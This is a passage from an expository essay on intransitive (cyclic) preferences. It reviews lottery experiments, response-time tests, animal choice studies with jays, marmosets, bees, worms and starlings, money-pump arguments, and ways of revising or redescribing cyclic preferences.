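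The £10 set gives the clearest result. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students cycled, and all 59 chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Among all 100, 77% chose a over b, 85% chose b over c, and 75% chose c over a. These shares sum to 2.37, which is too far above 2 to be a chance result with 100 students.

This result holds even though the students are pooled. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements, so the triangle inequality applies to a crowd with different rankings as well as to one person with changing moods. Ordinary errors cannot explain the result, because they would pull all three shares towards one half. At least some of these students must have preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a.

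The evidence from the second round was weaker. Sixty students cycled, but 18 of them cycled in the opposite direction, and the three shares summed to only 1.81. Between the two rounds the students had ranked all three lotteries together, which may have changed how they chose. The £10 set also wasn't typical. In a small pilot, 19 of 27 people had cycled on it, so the results for this set are better evidence that such preferences exist than of how common they are.

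In the ranking task, students put the certain £10 first of the three 48.5% of the time, yet they chose it over c only 35.5% of the time when those two were the only options. Anyone who ranks the £10 first also ranks it above c, so the first figure shouldn't be higher than the second. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that preferences between two lotteries depend on whether the third is available.

Birnbaum's reanalysis supports the original paper's main claim, although he had criticised its tests. Using the true and error model, he rejects transitivity at the 1% level in eight of the eleven sets. He considers the evidence for cycles convincing in three of them, where he estimates that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students truly held the cycle. The average estimate over all eleven sets is 18%, which he notes is higher than earlier studies of similar choices had found.

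The 51% estimate, for the £10 set, is the least reliable of the three. Under the model, about as many students should leave a pattern between rounds as join it, but 33 students left this cycle and only 13 joined it. The best fit also assigns the opposite cycle to 37% of students. At the estimated error rates, about 13 students should then have given that opposite cycle in both rounds, but none did. The model fits the other two sets reasonably well, so the 34% and 38% estimates are more reliable, though their confidence intervals are wide (19% to 52% and 24% to 59%).

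Birnbaum mainly disagrees about why the cycles occur. In the £10 set, b beats a with probability 2/3, a beats c with probability 2/3, and c beats b with probability 5/9. Students following the probable-winner rule would therefore have cycled in the opposite direction to most of those who did cycle. In his reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) accepts that the evidence is more convincing for cycles opposite to those the rule predicts. He says the two authors had been agnostic about the direction because they had also modelled the lotteries on older gambles known to produce these opposite cycles.

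The two sides ended up close to agreement about error. A minority of people have preference cycles over carefully chosen lotteries. Choices about other topics may produce no cycles. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* describes a test of moral preferences in which the choices of all 28 participants were compatible with noisy choice from a single ranking.

### Using response times

All the arguments so far depend on limits to the size or form of the errors. If errors can take any form, choice probabilities alone cannot rule out a ranking. Someone who chooses round the cycle with probability 0.7 could have the fixed ranking abc and choose wrongly between a and c 70% of the time. This can happen even when the errors average zero, if the person usually makes a small error in favour of c and occasionally a very large one in favour of a. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to deal with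 errors like these.

Their method relies on the finding that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. They assume that each time a person sees a and b, the person's preference has some strength, positive if it favours a and negative if it favours b. Random error changes this strength from one occasion to the next but averages zero, so the average strength is the true preference. The person chooses a when the strength is positive, and chooses faster the further it is from zero.

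The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Offer each pair many times and record every choice and how long it took.
2. Pick a deadline, such as one second, and count how often the person had chosen a by then and how often b.
3. Repeat the count for every possible deadline. If a is never behind and is sometimes ahead, conclude that the person prefers a to b. If the lead changes hands, draw no conclusion.
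4. Do the same for the other pairs, and check whether the preferences found in this way form a cycle.

In symbols, the condition for a over b is

p(a,b) × F(a,b)(t) ≥ p(b,a) × F(b,a)(t) for every time t

where F(a,b)(t) is the share of the choices of a that took no longer than t. For example, suppose a person chooses a 12 times and b 8 times. If a leads 5 to 2 after one second and 9 to 5 after two, and stays ahead after that, the method finds a preference for a. If b leads 4 to 1 after one second, it finds nothing, even though a wins 12 to 8 in the end.

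The deadlines matter because a fast choice means a strong preference. The number of choices of a within one second shows how often the preference for a exceeded a certain strength, and the same count for b shows how often the preference for b exceeded that strength. If a is ahead at every deadline, preferences for a exceed any given strength more often than preferences for b do, so the average preference must favour a.

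The method also works when moods change. Suppose the person who switches among abc, bca and cab gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. They prefer a to b by one point on two thirds of occasions and b to a by two points on the other third, so the average difference is zero. They choose a more often but b faster, so b leads at the short deadlines and the method is inconclusive. More generally, utility differences round a cycle sum to zero even if the utilities are temporary, so the three average strengths can't all be positive.

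Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) had 60 people make 960 choices each, covering 20 pairs. Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) had 30 people choose from ten pairs, 20 times each, while lying in a brain scanner. One of Kalenscher's participants faced these three gambles, among others:

- a: a 41% chance of $400
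- b: a 38% chance of $425
- c: a 35% chance of $450

This person chose a over b 65% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and c over a 60% of the time, and the response times supported all three preferences. Another participant's choices also violated weak stochastic transitivity, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times supported only two of the three preferences, so that cycle might be noise. The most common cycles that the method found resemble the first participant's. People accept a series of small reductions in the prize for slightly better odds, and then accept much worse odds to get the original prize back.

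The headline results, 19% for the first experiment and 14% for the second, are percentages of loops, not of people. A loop is a closed path through the options, such as a, b, c and back to a. The researchers list every loop and keep only those in which the method finds a preference for every pair along the way, which on average is 21% of a person's loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of the loops that remain, 19% and 14% contain a preference cycle, on average across people. Multiplying the averages suggests that the method finds cycles in roughly 4% of all loops in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. Every participant in the first experiment had at least one such cycle, and at least one participant in the second had none.

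The paper treats these results as a lower bound, because some of the discarded loops may also contain real cycles. It calls the evidence conclusive because no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain it. That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that how quickly people choose depends only on how strongly they prefer one option to the other, and in the same way for every pair. If people pick a gamble quickly because its numbers are easy to read, the method will overestimate how much they like it.

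The second assumption is more worrying. The mathematical result applies to a person's true choice probabilities and true distribution of response times, but the researchers substitute the frequencies and times they observed in a limited number of choices. The participant with the $400 gamble chose c over a 12 times out of 20, and a coin would give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. The deadlines make the condition harder to meet by chance, but not very hard. If a person made all 20 choices by tossing a coin, one option would stay level or ahead at every deadline about 35% of the time, using the raw counts. The researchers smooth the response times first, so their figure would differ somewhat. If the method found all three preferences for someone choosing this way, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

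The participants clearly did not choose at random throughout, since in Kalenscher's experiment the method found a preference for 77% of pairs on average. But a false cycle may need only one pair for which choices are nearly random. One could measure this problem by simulating people who have rankings and realistic error rates, giving them the same number of choices as the participants, and counting the cycles the method finds. Without such a comparison, 19% and 14% are hard to interpret as lower bounds.

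The paper that extends the method to cycles is still a working paper. As of June 2026, Alós-Ferrer's *Publications* lists no journal version of it. The list does include the original method, which assumes transitive preferences and appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021.

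## Check whether the chooser changed: experiments with food

Repeating each pair many times helps with random error, but it causes another problem if the chooser changes between trials. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices form a cycle because her hunger changed between them, but at any one of those moments she could have ranked all three.

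With people, a researcher can avoid this by describing the options and asking about all three pairs at once. Animals have to learn about the options by eating them, which affects how hungry they are. If one pair of options is more filling than another, the animal's hunger will differ between pairs, and its choices may form a cycle even if its preferences at any given level of hunger do not.

### Gray jays and raisins

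The biologist Thomas Waite looked for cycles in twelve wild gray jays in Algonquin Provincial Park, Ontario, in the autumn of 1997. Gray jays hide hundreds of pieces of food a day in trees and rely on them through the winter. Waite put raisins inside two tubes of wire mesh. On each visit a jay could hop into one tube, take the raisins and fly off to hide them. He assumed that going deeper into a tube felt more dangerous. There were three options:

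- a: one raisin, 28 cm into the tube
- b: two raisins, 42 cm into the tube
- c: three raisins, 56 cm into the tube

Each jay made 50 choices in a row between the same two options, then had a five-minute break before the next pair. Waite switched the sides after every visit and tested two birds in each of the six possible orders of the pairs. The table shows how often each bird made each choice. The last column gives the sum of the three shares, as proportions, for comparison with the triangle inequality's limit of 2.

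| Bird | a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 74% | 68% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 56% | 86% | 66% | 2.08 |
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 2.20 |
| 4 | 68% | 82% | 62% | 2.12 |
| 5 | 78% | 100% | 52% | 2.30 |
| 6 | 58% | 74% | 50% | 1.82 |
| 7 | 66% | 72% | 48% | 1.86 |
| 8 | 74% | 82% | 46% | 2.02 |
| 9 | 82% | 92% | 44% | 2.18 |
| 10 | 66% | 80% | 44% | 1.90 |
| 11 | 86% | 74% | 42% | 2.02 |
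| 12 | 84% | 86% | 40% | 2.10 |

All twelve birds chose a over b and b over c more than half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires a over c to be at least as common as either of those choices. For every bird it was the least common of the three, which clearly violates the condition, and no bird significantly preferred a to c. If the three pairs had been equally hard, the same pair would have come last for all twelve birds in only about one in 177,000 experiments.

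The evidence for a full cycle is much weaker. Only five of the twelve birds chose c over a more than half the time, and the average was 52%, close to indifference. Weak stochastic transitivity allows a bird to be exactly indifferent between a and c. Birds 1 and 2 had the strongest preference for c over a, but they hardly preferred a to b. Bird 3 is the best candidate for a cycle. It chose a over b and b over c by clear majorities, and c over a 32 times out of 50. A bird with no preference between c and a would choose c at least 32 times in 50 with a probability of about 3%, and among twelve such birds there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one would.

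Eight birds have a sum above 2, but chance could reasonably explain seven of these results, especially since twelve birds were tested. The exception, bird 5, chose b over c on all 50 visits, a over b on 39, and c over a on 26. A mixture of rankings would produce a result this extreme only about once in a thousand tries. However, choosing c over a on 26 of 50 visits does not show that bird 5 preferred c to a.

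The jays' choices resemble those of the employer who hires by IQ and experience. Options a and b differ by one raisin and 14 cm, and so do b and c. Options a and c differ by twice as much in both, so a jay that simply weighed raisins against distance should have found it easiest to choose a over c. Waite suggested that the birds might take the nearer food unless the deeper tube held many more raisins. He also considered that a's value might depend on which option it was paired with.

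### Marmosets, hungry and sated

Hunger can also affect how consistently an animal chooses. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, Yamada (2017) had six marmosets choose between pairs of foods drawn from a set of five, including banana, apple and white bread. He changed their feeding times so that they were sated, hungry or somewhere in between, and offered each of the ten pairs twice in each condition. The monkeys made only two choices a day so that the test itself would not fill them up.

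On average, 15.8% of triples were cyclic when the monkeys were sated, 15.4% in the middle condition and 5.4% when they were hungry. Choosing by coin toss would give 25%. The difference between conditions is only just significant (p = 0.039), which is unsurprising with six animals.

Hunger did not seem to change which foods each monkey liked. Yamada scored each food by how often the monkey chose it. The scores did not differ significantly between conditions and were moderately correlated across them (0.40 to 0.53). Hungry monkeys were more likely to choose the food with the higher score. This suggests that the cycles came from noise. If the monkeys had really preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a, choosing more reliably should have produced more cycles, but it produced fewer.

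The number of inconsistent answers supports the same conclusion. Suppose a monkey has one ranking and chooses wrongly with probability e on every pair. It will then reverse its choice on a pair with probability 2e(1 − e), as in the true and error model, and produce a cycle on three pairs with probability

(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e(1 − e)

which is exactly half as large. Yamada's monkeys split their two choices on 43% of pairs when sated and 30% when hungry, so errors of this kind would make about 22% and 15% of triples cyclic. The actual figures were lower. Errors probably happened mostly between foods the monkey liked about equally, and such errors produce fewer cycles. In any case, there are no cycles left over for real cyclic preferences to explain.

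### Bees and worms

Sharoni Shafir's 1994 experiment with honeybees used artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. As with the jays' tubes, a bee had to trade a larger reward against easier access. In Yamada's summary of the evidence, most bees satisfied weak stochastic transitivity but some did not. However, *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), in which Regenwetter and his co-authors set out their case for the triangle inequality, reconsiders more than twenty studies of people and animals and argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking.

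*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) later reported a more convincing cycle in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with only 302 neurons. In each test, 100 to 200 worms started in the middle of a dish with a different chemical on each side, and the researchers counted how many went to each. Some of these chemicals are released by bacteria that the worm eats. At certain concentrations, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole (a) to isoamyl alcohol (b), isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl (c), and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle held up in tests on fourteen separate days.

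Each dish shows the combined choices of many worms, so the result could be a Condorcet cycle. To check this, the researchers took the few worms that had chosen a over c and tested them again. If those worms had a different ranking from the rest, they should have chosen a again, but they significantly preferred c. The worms were genetically identical and raised in the same conditions.

To find the cause, the researchers spread a little c throughout the dish, which made the worms less attracted to a. With more c, the worms avoided a. Spreading a through the dish did not affect their attraction to c. Both chemicals activate the same pair of smell-sensing neurons, called AWA. These neurons normally attract the worm to a, while other neurons push it weakly away. When c is present, AWA responds less to a, and the push away becomes stronger than the attraction. Mutant worms without the AWA receptor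 for c remained attracted to a even when c was in the background. A milder effect occurs between a and b, which may be why the worms choose a over b even though b is more attractive by itself.

So a is less attractive to the worm when c is nearby, and a single score for a cannot capture this. A useful next test would be whether the mutants lose the whole cycle as well.

Such cycles were rare even among worms. The researchers compared 28 options, most of them the same seven chemicals at different strengths. They could classify 243 sets of three different chemicals with statistical confidence, and only 3% of these were full cycles. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the same species chooses between actual foods as if it were maximising utility.

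### How often people cycle over food

Yamada compares his hungry monkeys with people in an earlier study, who produced cyclic triples 4% of the time. Neither this low rate nor the monkeys' rate shows whether the cycles were real or errors. A study of chocolate bars comes closer to telling them apart.

Earlier studies had found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, where brain activity rises with how much a person values an option, make more cyclic choices than other people. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) compared thirteen such patients with ten people who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and twenty healthy people. Everyone chose between chocolate bars, between artworks and between gambles.

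Part of the experiment repeated the earlier studies, with many options and one choice per pair. Across the three categories, 9.9% of the patients' choices were "cyclical", compared with 5.7% for healthy people. These percentages are not comparable with Yamada's, because they count single choices rather than triples. Yu and colleagues ranked the options by how often the person chose them, and called a choice cyclical if the person took a lower-ranked option over a higher-ranked one, so an ordinary slip counts as cyclical.

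The other part offered every pair from a set of five options fifteen times, so that the researchers could use the triangle inequality. They had picked chocolate bars that people tend to like about equally, which makes inconsistent choices more likely. One patient's choices among three of the bars came out as follows:

- a over b, 12 times out of 15
- b over c, 8 times out of 15
- c over a, 8 times out of 15

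The majorities form a cycle, but two of them would disappear if the patient had changed one answer. The three shares sum to 1.87, well within the limit of 2, so a person who switches among rankings could easily produce them.

None of the patients or the people with other frontal damage significantly violated the triangle inequality for chocolate. One healthy person did (p = 0.02), but with 43 people and a 5% significance level, one such result is no more than we would expect by chance. The patients' preferences were less stable than other people's, but there is no sign that they were cyclic. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of studies of such patients, also describes the reported effects on transitivity as small and not always present.

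When choosing gambles, by contrast, five of the same 43 people significantly violated the triangle inequality, including four of the twenty healthy ones. Fifteen repeats are too few to detect a mild cycle, so some of these people may have had mild cycles over chocolate as well. But strong food cycles like the pizza eater's seem to be uncommon, at least among similar products that people know well.

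### When hunger depends on the pair

If a person's hunger varies at random from one choice to the next, their choices will still satisfy the triangle inequality, like those of the person with changing moods. But if hunger depends on which pair is on offer, the choices can violate any of the tests. For example, the diner always compares lamb with ice cream when she is hungry and coffee with lamb when she is full, so repeating the three questions every evening would only make her cycle look more certain.

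Schuck-Paim and colleagues showed with starlings how an experiment can cause such a change by accident. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter wait. The researchers also trained them with a third option, called a decoy, which gave less food for the waiting time than either of the others. In economic theory, an inferior option should not affect the choice between the other two. Researchers had found in earlier experiments that it does, and had taken this as a sign of irrational choice.

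There were two decoys, and birds trained with one of them ate more than birds trained with the other. The researchers separated the effect of the decoy from the effect of the food in three steps:

1. They left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food equal to what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the larger, later reward more strongly when they had eaten less.
2. They trained six birds with the decoys and let them eat different amounts. The birds' preferences shifted in the same direction, though the result was just short of significance (p = 0.06).
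3. They trained six other birds with the decoys but used extra food to make up the difference. The shift disappeared.

With six birds in a group, the third step could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself. The experiment tested decoys rather than cycles, so it shows that hunger can change a starling's choices but not that hunger has ever produced a cycle. *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings* (Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik, 2002) did test for cycles and found that the birds satisfied both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. Their options differed only in how variable the wait for food was, so a cycle like the jays' or the employer's, which needs at least two features to trade off, was unlikely.

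Hunger might explain the choices of Waite's jays. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for another of his experiments, in which one group of jays had collected about 62 raisins before the main test and the other about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward, perhaps because those jays had more to gain.

The explanation does not work well for the three-pair experiment. The order of the pairs cannot be responsible, because Waite used all six orders and every bird showed the same pattern. The birds did collect raisins at different rates. Based on the shares in the table, an average bird took about 65 raisins in 50 visits when choosing between a and b, 109 between b and c, and 102 between a and c. The difference of seven raisins between the last two totals is unlikely to explain why the birds took c on 18% of visits when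 the alternative was b and on 52% when it was a. And if having fewer raisins makes jays bolder, they should have been boldest when choosing between a and b, but they took the nearer raisin on 71% of those visits.

Hunger might explain the cycle in Shafir's bees. The flowers held different amounts of nectar, so a bee might have been fuller while choosing between one pair than another. Equalising the nectar would test this. Hunger cannot explain the worms' cycle, because the worms needed no training and had all gone without food for about the same time. In the chocolate experiment, the researchers presented the pairs in a mixed order, usually over two days. People's appetites may have changed during the experiment, but they were not consistently hungrier when choosing between one pair than another.

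Mixing the pairs in this way is the simplest precaution in any experiment with repeated choices. Waite tested one pair at a time in blocks of 50 visits, so anything that built up during a block affected only that pair. But mixing cannot remove an effect that the options themselves have at the moment of choice, such as c's effect on the worm's response to a.

### Cycles that help an animal survive

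Biologists have also asked whether a cycle could be the best way to behave. Natural selection should favour choices that maximise fitness, roughly the number of offspring an animal leaves. Although fitness is a single number, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that a well-adapted animal need not have a ranking, because an option it turns down today may still be useful tomorrow. They describe such an option as insurance against a run of bad luck.

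A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose an animal will survive if it gets one proper meal in the next two days, and has the same two feeding places to choose from on both days. The three possible places are:

- a is safe, but has food only half the time.
- b always has food, but a predator kills the animal there 10% of the time.
- c has a small amount of food, which is enough today but would not save an animal that had already gone a day without eating. A predator kills the animal there 15% of the time.

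If the places are a and b, the animal should try a first. Half the time it eats, and otherwise it can go to b tomorrow and survive with probability 90%. Its chance of survival is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, compared with 90% if it goes straight to b. If the places are b and c, it should choose b, which gives it a 90% chance instead of 85%. If they are a and c, it should choose c, which gives it an 85% chance. Starting with a would give it only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, because c will be no help tomorrow and the animal would have to try a again.

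The animal should therefore choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. It makes no errors, it starts each choice equally hungry, and its only goal is to survive. The cycle occurs because a is a better place to start when the animal can fall back on b. If the place it turned down always disappeared overnight, a would give a 75% chance of survival in both pairs, and the animal would rank b first, c second and a last.

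*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) uses a model based on time rather than danger to show that an animal trying to gain food as fast as possible can also have intransitive choices. If the same two foods were always available, the animal should keep taking whichever gives more energy per minute, and its choices would be transitive because those rates form a ranking. In the model, however, a food that is available now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return, and the foods on offer are a clue to what the animal is likely to find next. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that different fruits take different amounts of time to eat, so an animal that prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple should not necessarily prefer an orange to an apple. While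 eating a slow fruit, the animal may miss something better, and how much this matters depends on what else is around.

These models could apply to the jays, because the other tube was always there on the next visit. But the jays faced the same two options for 50 visits, so a bird that understood this had no reason to expect either to disappear. The time-based model fits only if the jays were following a rule suited to a forest, where food comes and goes. The insurance model applies only if a bird treated one tube as a fallback for the other, and we can't tell from Waite's data whether any did. One could test this by removing the rejected option for the rest of the day after each choice. If a jay's preference for a over c then became as strong as its other preferences, the insurance model would be a good explanation.

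For the worms, the models provide at most a reason why the cycle might have evolved. Diacetyl may be a useful sign of which bacteria are nearby, so avoiding trimethylthiazole when both are present could help a worm find food. This avoidance could equally be a side effect of detecting both smells with the same neurons. Iwanir and colleagues note that the concentrations they used may not be typical of the worm's natural surroundings, so the cycle may rarely occur there.

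## Decide whether to revise the preferences, redescribe the options or keep the cycle

A person who finds a cycle in their preferences that chance or hunger doesn't explain can respond in three ways. They can revise at least one preference so that their preferences form a ranking. The best reason to do so is that the cycle could lead them to pay for something they could have had for nothing. They can redescribe the options, treating mushrooms chosen over onions as a different option from mushrooms turned down for pineapple. This makes sense when the alternative on offer changes what the person gets. Or they can keep the cycle, if they have a good reason for each preference and dropping any of them would mean ignoring that reason.

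### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument for revising is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the chooser with what they began with and less money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the pizza eater is about to receive a slice with mushrooms, and the trades go like this:

1. The seller offers pineapple instead, for a penny. The eater prefers pineapple to mushrooms and pays.
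2. The seller offers onions instead of pineapple, for free. The eater prefers onions and accepts.
3. The seller offers mushrooms instead of onions, for free. The eater prefers mushrooms and accepts.

The eater now has the mushroom slice again and one penny less, and the seller can start over.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives the example that started this literature and credits it to Norman Dalkey. A job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500 in pay. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is then $1,000. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who takes $20 for each swap of contract,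 so the candidate ends up with his original offer and $60 less. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was about exploitation. Its point may have been that the candidate would regret whichever job he took, because he would prefer one of the others.

The trades with the pizza seller work only if the eater does not think ahead. If the eater knows all three offers in advance, and that a refusal ends the series, they can accept the first trade and refuse the second. They know that at the third offer they would swap onions for mushrooms, so accepting the second would leave them with mushrooms, and they prefer pineapple. They therefore end up with pineapple for a penny, which they consider a fair price. Gustafsson traces this reply to Schick in 1986.

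*Money Pump with Foresight* answers it with a more persistent seller. In Gustafsson's version, the seller repeats any offer the eater refuses, makes at most three offers in all, and charges the penny on the last trade. If the eater refuses onions at the second offer, the seller will offer them again, and the eater will accept. The choice at the second offer is therefore between onions and mushrooms minus a penny, and the eater prefers the mushrooms. The same reasoning leads them to accept the first offer, so they complete the cycle.

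This depends on a doubtful assumption, which is that the eater expects to choose sensibly even after having made a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore looked for a pump that needs less. The one in *Money-Pump Arguments* asks for the money first. The eater has the mushroom slice, and the seller makes each offer only if the eater has refused the one before:

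1. Pay a penny, and the seller leaves.
2. Swap the mushrooms for onions.
3. Swap the mushrooms for pineapple.

At the third offer the eater would take the pineapple. They prefer onions to pineapple, so they would accept the onions at the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to onions. The eater prefers mushrooms to onions by more than a penny, so they pay the seller to leave, although they could have kept the mushrooms and the penny by refusing three times. Since the sensible choice ends the series at once, the argument works without assuming anything about what the eater would do after a mistake. Someone with a ranking would never pay. If they liked mushrooms best they would refuse all three offers, and otherwise they would wait for their favorite topping.

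The seller can charge more by making a longer series of offers. If the eater would always pay an extra penny for the topping they prefer, the seller can arrange the offers so that each one costs slightly more than the next but has a better topping. The eater then takes the first offer, which is the most expensive. Gustafsson gives a version that costs the eater over $1 million, though at a penny an offer it would need about a hundred million offers.

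Nobody is likely to meet such a seller, and Gustafsson doesn't claim otherwise. He argues that whether a person is rational should not depend on who they meet, so preferences that would fail in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. That may settle the matter for a theory of rationality, but it gives a diner little practical reason to worry about cyclic food preferences.

### Remembering past trades

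At the end of Yudkowsky's series of trades, the eater might refuse the mushrooms, having paid a penny to get rid of them a minute earlier. A post on the forum LessWrong, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the pumps only work on people who forget what they have done. Another LessWrong text, *a confusion about preference orderings*, lists among the pump's assumptions that past trades do not change what the person wants now. An eater with a memory could plan to refuse every offer and keep to the plan.

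Gustafsson replies that the free slice is a sunk cost. By the time the eater is choosing between keeping onions and paying a penny for mushrooms, the chance to have mushrooms for nothing has gone and should not affect the choice. He also argues that if the plan makes the eater stop preferring pineapple to mushrooms, they have revised their preferences, which is what the money pump was supposed to persuade them to do. If they still prefer pineapple but refuse it to keep to the plan, they are choosing against their own preference.

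The point about sunk costs is the weaker of the two, because people who keep to sensible plans often do better than people who reconsider at every step, and here the planner ends up a penny richer. But the planner's success doesn't do much to support keeping the cycle, because memory protects the eater's money by stopping them from acting on one of the three preferences whenever doing so would be expensive.

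### Going round in one's head

A cycle can waste time even when no seller charges for each switch. Someone reading a menu might keep one topping in mind and switch whenever they think of a better one. They start with mushrooms, switch to pineapple, then to onions, and then back to mushrooms. If they treated the three toppings as equally good, they could stop and consider a fourth, which might be better than all of them.

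This problem is more realistic than the money pump, because nobody has to design the offers, and it is also easier to escape. Someone who notices that they are cycling through the toppings can pick any one and eat it without changing their preferences. They will still feel the same regret as the job candidate, since there is always another topping they would have preferred.

### Whether people want to revise

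In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people consider such choices mistakes. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw a set of rules, with coloured circles representing lotteries they knew little about. The transitivity rule would select A over C for anyone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants could use the rule or make the choice themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. Eighty-three percent wanted the transitivity rule, while only 11% wanted the opposite rule, which would select C over A.

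In the second stage, participants chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to produce violations. Of those who had wanted the transitivity rule, 43% broke it. In the third stage, they saw the rule and their conflicting choices side by side, and could change either, both or neither. The table shows what they did and includes results for the opposite rule for comparison.

| | Transitivity (41 violations) | Opposite rule (22 violations) |
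|---|---|---|
| **Changed their choices to fit the rule** | 66% | 0% |
| **Gave up the rule** | 5% | 50% |
| **Changed nothing** | 17% | 23% |
| **Made some other change** | 12% | 27% |

The comparison tests whether people changed their answers simply because a screen showed them a conflict. If they did, some of them should also have changed their choices to fit the opposite rule, but nobody did. Only about a dozen people had wanted that rule, though.

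The experiment doesn't show that people want to give up a stable cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would take it back after seeing it explained, so even a random slip counts. People are probably happy to correct a slip, but the students who gave the same cycle twice in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment might have been less willing. Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked people to reconsider only rules they had already endorsed, which leaves out anyone who never wanted to be transitive.

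Later experiments found less support for such rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), first circulated by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues in 2024, used a modified design to test transitivity and three other rules. The share of people who wanted a rule ranged from about 40% to over 80%. Roughly a quarter of participants broke a given rule in a clearly interpretable way, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* also reports that people chose the rules less often than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and that more of those who broke a rule preferred to drop it. Both results combine several rules, so the figures for transitivity alone could be quite different. But it is no longer safe to assume that most people would correct a cycle if someone pointed it out.

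### Choosing which preference to reverse

Someone who does want to revise must decide which preference to give up. The money pump doesn't help with that choice because, as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out, any of the six possible rankings of three toppings would prevent the loss.

One method is to reverse as few preferences as possible. This means listing every ranking, counting how many of the person's preferences each one contradicts, and adopting the ranking with the lowest count. The method works well when a single preference conflicts with the rest. Suppose another customer prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, onions to mushrooms, and both pineapple and mushrooms to olives, but prefers olives to onions. These preferences form two three-way cycles, one through pineapple and one through mushrooms, and both include the preference for olives over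 onions. Reversing that preference is the only single change that removes both cycles, and it leaves the ranking onions, pineapple, mushrooms, olives.

The original pizza eater is harder to help.

| Ranking, best first | Preferences it reverses |
|---|---|
| onions, pineapple, mushrooms | mushrooms over onions |
| pineapple, mushrooms, onions | onions over pineapple |
| mushrooms, onions, pineapple | pineapple over mushrooms |
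| onions, mushrooms, pineapple | pineapple over mushrooms, mushrooms over onions |
| pineapple, onions, mushrooms | onions over pineapple, mushrooms over onions |
| mushrooms, pineapple, onions | onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms |

Three rankings tie for best. Each reverses one of the preferences, and each puts a different topping first. Every topping beats one other and loses to one other, so any method that uses only these three preferences and treats the toppings alike has no basis for choosing between them.

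The strength of the preferences can break the tie. The participant in the brain scanner who faced the $400 gamble preferred c to a by the smallest of the three majorities, so giving up that preference would change the fewest choices. If all three majorities were equal, the tie would remain. The weakest preference also isn't always the mistaken one. Gambles a and c differed more from each other in both prize and odds than either did from b, so the participant may have found a and c the easiest pair to compare.

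The eater could also declare all three toppings equally good. That gives the eater a utility function and favours no topping, but it discards all three preferences instead of one. niplav (2023), an online writer, uses seven criteria to compare two methods of making inconsistent preferences consistent, and finds that two of the criteria are incompatible. So a person may have to judge between methods as well as toppings.

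### Redescribing the options

If the eater doesn't want to give up any of the three preferences, they can describe the options in more detail. Call "mushrooms when onions were on offer" one option and "mushrooms when pineapple was on offer" another, and do the same for the other toppings. There are now six options, and each of the eater's preferences concerns a different pair of them:

- onions when pineapple was on offer, over pineapple when onions were
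- pineapple when mushrooms were on offer, over mushrooms when pineapple was
- mushrooms when onions were on offer, over onions when mushrooms were

No option appears twice, so there is no cycle. A utility of 1 for the first option in each line and 0 for the second represents all three preferences.

This would have worked whatever the eater had chosen. Giving 1 to the option a person takes and 0 to the one they reject fits any set of choices between pairs, even those made by tossing a coin, so the resulting utility function can't be used to predict the choice from a new pair. It doesn't summarize the choices either. Nine numbers would be enough for Rubinstein's nine travel packages if the student's answers formed a ranking, but redescribing the options would require 72, twice the number of questions.

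The new utility function also compares some options that the eater could never choose between. Nobody can offer a choice between "mushrooms when the only alternative was onions" and "mushrooms when the only alternative was pineapple", because making the offer would change the alternatives.

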